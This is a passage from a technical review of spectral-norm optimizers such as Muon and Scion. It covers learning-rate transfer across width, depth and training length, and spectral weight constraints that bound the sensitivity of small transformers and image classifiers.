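In *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) trace optimizers based on the spectral norm to 2015 work by David Carlson and colleagues. They attribute Muon's popularity to its results in public contests to train small models quickly, and to its use in training large language models, including the Kimi, DeepSeek and Trinity series. Muon's adoption by several developers is good evidence that it works at large scale. Measuring its advantage over Adam would require training the same large model with both optimizers, each well tuned.

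### Later tests across depth

Pot and colleagues tested changes in depth with Scion, an optimizer that Thomas Pethick and colleagues introduced in 2025. In their language models, Scion updates hidden matrices much as Muon does, but it uses only the sign of each averaged gradient entry for the embedding and output matrices. The standard version, unlike the unconstrained one, also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The method Pot and colleagues call Complete Scion multiplies each residual block by $1/L^\alpha$ and the blocks' learning rate by $L^{\alpha-1}$, where $L$ is the depth. With $\alpha=1$, the learning rate needs no correction for depth.

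They trained transformers of width 768 with 2 to 32 layers on about 2.7 billion tokens of web text. With $\alpha=1$, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant. At 32 layers, two neighbouring rates, one double the other, gave losses within 0.024% of each other, so choosing the worse one would have barely raised the loss. With $\alpha=1/2$, the corresponding difference was 0.037%. In a comparison with one run per setting, $\alpha=1$ gave the best losses overall.

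Their image results were more mixed. On ImageNet, the best learning rate stayed the same across depths. On CIFAR-10, the loss curves had different shapes at different depths, and in one test with $\alpha=1/2$, two candidate rates for the deepest network gave losses that differed by 6.3%.

Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, found good transfer across depth with both values of $\alpha$. They used AdamW, a common version of Adam with weight decay, and scaling rules derived from μP, without normalizing updates in the modular norm. Their largest model did slightly better with $\alpha=1/2$, so the two studies disagree about which value gives the lower loss. But together they support the simpler reading of the 2024 results, that much of the transfer across depth comes from the residual factor and the learning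 rate that goes with it.

### Later tests across width

Pot and colleagues' separate width test was much smaller, using a three-layer model trained on Shakespeare's text for 122 steps. The best learning rate stayed mostly the same across widths. In the least precise case they reported, two candidate rates for the largest model gave losses about 2.9% apart.

They also increased width and depth together, from 6 layers of width 384 to 24 layers of width 1,536. The largest model had about 680 million weights in its blocks. The results were encouraging, but all three sizes trained on the same 2.7 billion tokens, which gave the largest model about four tokens per weight, compared with the usual recommendation of about twenty.

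The normalized transformer, or nGPT, shows that controlling the size of the weights is not enough to make the best learning rate transfer across widths. Ilya Loshchilov and colleagues designed it to keep the network's internal vectors at length one, and it also rescales the rows or columns of each weight matrix to length one at every training step. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, trained versions with 0.26 to 3.22 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens, varying only the width. The best learning rate did not transfer across these models, though it transferred reasonably well across depths from 8 to 128 layers without any correction.

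The failure across width makes sense because nGPT normalizes the weights but uses Adam's updates, so its learning rate still needs a width correction. At five times the width, the learning rate should be five times smaller if updates align fully with their inputs, but only about 2.2 times smaller if they behave like random matrices.

Shigida and colleagues measured the alignment and found that it was strong early in training and then fell close to the random case. They chose an exponent halfway between the two, which makes the learning rate about 3.3 times smaller when the width is five times larger. With this and several other corrections, which they call νGPT, the best rate transferred almost perfectly across width, and the models performed as well as tuned nGPT or slightly better. Under the standard μP correction, which assumes full alignment, the best rate drifted slightly upward with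 width.

These measurements also raise the question of whether, under the modular norm, the best learning rate could still change as networks get wider. The spectral norm measures only the largest effect an update could have. If inputs line up less well with an update's strongest direction in wider networks, updates with the same norm will have smaller effects there.

Pot and colleagues cite Atli Kosson and colleagues, who found that μP's alignment assumption holds only briefly at the start of training in realistic large-scale settings. For most of training, weight decay did more than μP to keep the changes in a network's internal vectors consistent across widths. The 2024 modular norm experiments did not use weight decay.

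### Longer training

Developers usually train larger models on more data. The modular norm does not correct for this, since it depends on the architecture and the masses but not on the number of training steps. The 2024 tests of width and depth could not reveal the problem because every run had the same length.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that, at a fixed batch size, the best learning rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. Shigida and colleagues found a slower decline, roughly as one over the cube root. For a run 16 times as long, the first rule divides the learning rate by 4 and the second by about 2.5. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed and added data by enlarging each batch, the best rate barely changed. A learning rate from a short run on a small model may therefore need adjusting for a longer run, even if it transfers perfectly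 across width and depth.

### Separate settings for different parts of a network

The masses let different parts of a network learn at different speeds, and later work suggests that such choices are worth tuning. Pot and colleagues studied this with Scion's radii, which scale the size of each layer's updates. They varied the ratio between the radius for the embedding and output layers and the radius for the hidden layers, and found that the best combination of ratio and learning rate stayed nearly the same across depths. In the largest model of their joint width and depth test, changing the ratio from 30 to 20 at the same learning rate changed the loss by only 0.03%. They call this evidence preliminary. In the smaller Shakespeare models, which used a different architecture and different norms, good ratios were close to 1, so a good ratio, like a good mass, may depend on the architecture.

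Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned much more finely. They divided a transformer into 13 types of module and searched for separate learning rates, weight decay and other settings for each type, with some settings also varying by depth. At 50 million parameters, a model with the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. They then used the separate settings, without further tuning, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 26 billion training tokens, about 420 times the compute. It reached the same loss 27% faster than a model with transferred shared settings. (A figure in the paper gives a speed-up of 1.32 times at about 600 times the compute.)

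The advantage persisted at the larger scale but was much smaller. Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't know whether the settings transferred imperfectly or whether separate settings matter less in larger models. A full search at the larger size could distinguish these explanations, but the purpose of transfer is to avoid that search.

In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*, Filatov, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with Scion and found that the best combinations of learning rate and batch size gave the output layer's weights the same operator norm across different model sizes and amounts of data. They describe this as a necessary condition for the best loss, so reaching the right norm doesn't guarantee that the other settings are right. They could not explain why the best norm stays constant.

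## Training transformers with an enforced limit on sensitivity

Large and colleagues started training from matrices of norm 1 and let the norms grow, so nothing fixed the trained network's sensitivity in advance. Newhouse and colleagues kept the averaged residual connections and attention scaling from that work but added a weight constraint, an operation that runs after every update and keeps each matrix's norm below a chosen limit, $\sigma_\text{max}$. They also removed layer normalization, because it can greatly magnify changes to small vectors.

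### Why Muon makes hard limits possible

Knowing how much a single update can add to the spectral norm of the weights makes it easier to keep that norm below a limit. With Adam, this amount isn't known in advance, because the spectral norm of an update depends on how its entries are arranged. The singular values of a Muon update are all about equal to the learning rate $\eta$, so each update adds at most $\eta$ to the norm of the weights, provided Muon's approximation never produces a singular value above $\eta$.

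This is why weight decay of strength $\lambda$ can hold the norm to $1/\lambda$. It multiplies the weights by $1-\lambda\eta$ at each step, so a matrix of norm $w$ ends the step with a norm of at most

$$(1-\lambda\eta)\,w+\eta.$$

At $w=1/\lambda$, the decay removes exactly $\eta$, the most the update can add, so a matrix that starts within the limit stays there. The learning rate cancels out, so the limit still holds if the rate falls during training. Newhouse and colleagues suggest this may be why weight decay worked better with Muon than with AdamW in their experiments.

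The usual $\lambda=0.1$ gives a loose limit of 10 per matrix. Setting $\lambda=1$ lowers the limit to 1, but the stronger decay shrinks every singular value by the same factor, including those far below the limit.

### What the constraints do to the singular values

Suppose the limit is 1, and an update with learning rate 0.1 has left a matrix with singular values 1.1, 1.05 and 0.5. Four of the methods that the researchers tested would change them like this:

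| Method | Effect on the singular values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | Rescales all of them so that the largest equals the limit | 1, 0.95, 0.45 |
| Spectral soft cap | Shrinks large ones much more than small ones | 1, 0.97, 0.50 |
| Spectral hard cap | Lowers those above the limit to the limit | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Spectral hammer | Sets only the largest to the limit | 1, 1.05, 0.5 |

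Like Muon, both caps rely on approximations built from matrix multiplications. The soft cap applies two polynomials in turn:

$$x\;\longmapsto\;x-\alpha x^3,\qquad\text{then}\qquad x\;\longmapsto\;x+\alpha x^3.$$

For a small singular value, the second polynomial almost exactly reverses the first, so the value falls by only about $3\alpha^2x^5$. In the example, $\alpha\approx0.16$ lowers 1.1 to 1 but lowers 0.5 by less than half a percent. Newhouse and colleagues prove that a suitable $\alpha$ exists for any chosen limit and learning rate when Muon supplies the updates. The smallest such $\alpha$ depends on the learning rate, and they find it by solving a quartic equation.

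The hard cap reuses the operation that Muon applies to its updates. The cap's approximation error doesn't shrink with the learning rate, so errors can build up late in training, when the updates are tiny.

The spectral hammer leaves the example matrix with a norm of 1.05, still above the limit. It suits Adam, whose updates tend to act mainly along a few directions, but Muon's updates act along all directions at once, so several singular values can cross the limit in a single step.

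The researchers also tested ordinary weight decay, spectral weight decay (which subtracts a fraction of the largest singular value) and Stiefel projection (which pushes all singular values toward one). They trained about 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text. Muon reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. On CIFAR-10 with Muon, spectral normalization and both caps came within 1% of weight decay's accuracy, with lower bounds. With AdamW, only the hammer, which doesn't guarantee a limit, gave a competitive tradeoff between loss and bound.

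### A robustness test on images

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly to make a classifier fail. Newhouse and colleagues attacked two fully connected networks on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Both networks were about 45% accurate on unaltered images. The one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. As the attacks grew stronger, the network with the lower bound lost accuracy more gradually. It also assigned a lower probability to the correct answer before the attacks.

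The smaller bound gives a much stronger guarantee. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which the classifier turns into ten scores. If the correct class scores 1 higher than the next-highest class, a bound of 15.2 rules out any successful attack of Euclidean size below about 0.8, while a bound of 7,618.8 rules out only those below about 0.0016.

But the top score may not lead the others by the same amount in both networks. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 also divides its bound by 1,000, without changing any of its answers. A low bound is useful only if the scores remain well separated, so the measured attacks are better evidence than the ratio of the bounds. However, the two networks differed in their optimizer as well as their constraint, so the lower bound may not explain all of the difference in the attack results.

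### Computing the bound for a transformer

Finding a network's exact sensitivity is computationally hard, so Newhouse and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the norms of its matrices. They calculate this bound one residual connection at a time, using the largest RMS norm of the vectors at any position in a text as the measure of their overall size.

Their larger transformer has 24 residual connections. If the network has bound $K$ before one of these connections, and the block has bound $B$, the bound afterward is

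$$\left(\tfrac{23}{24}+\tfrac{B}{24}\right)K.$$

With $B=1$, the averaged form has a total bound of 1 after 24 connections, while ordinary residual connections would allow $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million. With slightly more sensitive blocks, at $B=4$, the averaged form's bound is still only about 17.

For the small networks that process each position alone, $B$ is the product of the norms of their two matrices. This works because the researchers divided the GELU activation by 1.1289, its steepest slope, so that it never magnifies a change. (Their published formula divides $B$ by 1.1289 again, apparently by mistake, but this makes little difference to the results.)

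Attention is harder, because its sensitivity depends on the size of its inputs. If $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the largest norms of any query, key and value, the attention operation has bound

$$\max\left(1,\ v\cdot\max(q,k)\right).$$

The calculation therefore has to track how large the network's internal vectors could become. The word vectors start with a norm of at most 1, and each block can then increase the norm according to the size of its weights.

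Suppose every matrix in an attention block has norm 2 and the incoming vectors have norm 1. The queries, keys and values then have norm at most 2, so the attention operation has a sensitivity bound of 4. The matrices before and after it each multiply this bound by 2, so the bound for the whole block is 16. If the incoming vectors have grown to norm 3 in earlier layers, the same block has a bound of 144.

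If every matrix has norm at most 1, the bound on the size of the internal vectors doesn't grow, but the researchers couldn't get good performance under that limit. With norms of 16, the bound grows more than tenfold at each residual connection, reaching about $10^{25}$ after 24 of them. The bound on attention grows with the square of that size, so the bound for the whole network soon becomes extremely large.

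### Results on text

On Shakespeare's text, a three-layer transformer with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted the next character correctly 60% of the time. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger public nanoGPT model trained with AdamW for 2.5 times as many steps. The researchers warn that the public model may not have been carefully tuned. The best loss in their sweep was 1.20, with a bound of 6.02.

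These results required matrix norms of up to about 2. They also required giving each residual layer half the learning rate of the next, so that later layers trained more than earlier ones. Newhouse and colleagues say they do not know why this was necessary.

For a larger test, they started from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Their versions had 145 million parameters and trained on web text. The table gives the accuracy of next-token prediction and the largest entry in any internal vector over a batch of 393,000 tokens:

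| Constraint | $\sigma_\text{max}$ | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (speedrun baseline) | – | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

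The model with a bound of 10 has a meaningful guarantee but is a much worse language model than the baseline. Matching the baseline took four times as many tokens and a bound of $10^{264}$, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The constraint is only partly responsible for the extra tokens, because the researchers also removed several features that had made the baseline fast, including extra skip connections and trainable scales.

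The largest entry, 160, suggests that the bound is extremely loose. Real text evidently comes nowhere near the worst case that the bound assumes, in which every layer magnifies its input as much as possible and its output points in the direction that the next layer magnifies most.

Small internal vectors don't prove that the network is insensitive, though. The function $\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. The researchers reported attacks only on their image classifiers, so the true sensitivity of the accurate transformer remains unknown. Internal vectors can also stay small without a weight constraint. LipsFormer, an earlier design in the same comparison, limits sensitivity through its architecture and starting weights instead. Its largest entry was 61, although its accuracy was only 30.1%.

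The evidence on stability is more useful in practice. The constrained transformers could be trained without layer normalization or two other common safeguards against exploding attention scores and outputs, while the same architecture without weight constraints diverged. At this scale, limiting the weights can replace normalizing the internal vectors, though it makes training somewhat less efficient. The researchers did not test larger models, and they had to find good values for $\sigma_\text{max}$ and the output scale by trial and error.

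The enforced limit was only approximate, because spectral normalization estimated each matrix's norm with two rounds of power iteration. The true norms exceeded the limit by about 10%. If every matrix had norm 1.1 instead of 1, the bound across the 24 residual connections would rise from 1 to about 1.5, so a guarantee holds only if it uses accurately measured norms. Newhouse and colleagues list robotic control, resistance to adversarial attacks and AI safety protocols among the possible uses of such guarantees.

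### Whether the weights need direct control

Stable training is a more modest goal than a guaranteed bound on sensitivity and may not require hard limits on the weights. Bernstein proposed a very strict limit in his 2025 essay for Thinking Machines, written without Isola. His method, manifold Muon, keeps every singular value of a weight matrix at one. It chooses updates that almost preserve this property, so the weights need little correction afterward. In a very small CIFAR-10 test, it was more accurate than AdamW but took longer per step. Bernstein wrote that hard constraints "may not ultimately be the right way" to control weights.

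Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, fixed only the largest singular value. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, their optimizer reached AdamW's final loss in 19% fewer steps, compared with 12% fewer for Muon. But each of their optimizer's steps took 11% longer than Muon's, so Muon would have reached that loss in slightly less time. A simpler version, which rescales each matrix before a Muon update, added only 1% to the step time and had almost the same average benchmark score as the full method.

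Zhao (2026), in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP*, argues that controlling the updates is enough up to a width of about 4,096. Zhao's optimizer, Muon++, removes the part of each update that acts on the weight matrix's strongest direction. This keeps the norm fixed as long as the step is smaller than the gap between the two largest singular values. But repeated updates could close that gap, and it is already close to zero in very wide random matrices, so Zhao adds explicit rescaling for those. The argument is theoretical, and the paper includes no training runs to test it.

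Some experiments suggest that letting weight norms grow works better than fixing them. In *MuonGS*, Glentis, Li and Hong (2026) removed only the part of each update that points along the current weights, which lets the weights' Frobenius norm grow slowly. In long training runs of models with 160 and 400 million parameters, this gave lower losses than holding the norm fixed, with an estimated speed-up of up to 15%, measured in training tokens. But because the weights can keep growing, the method doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz bound chosen in advance.
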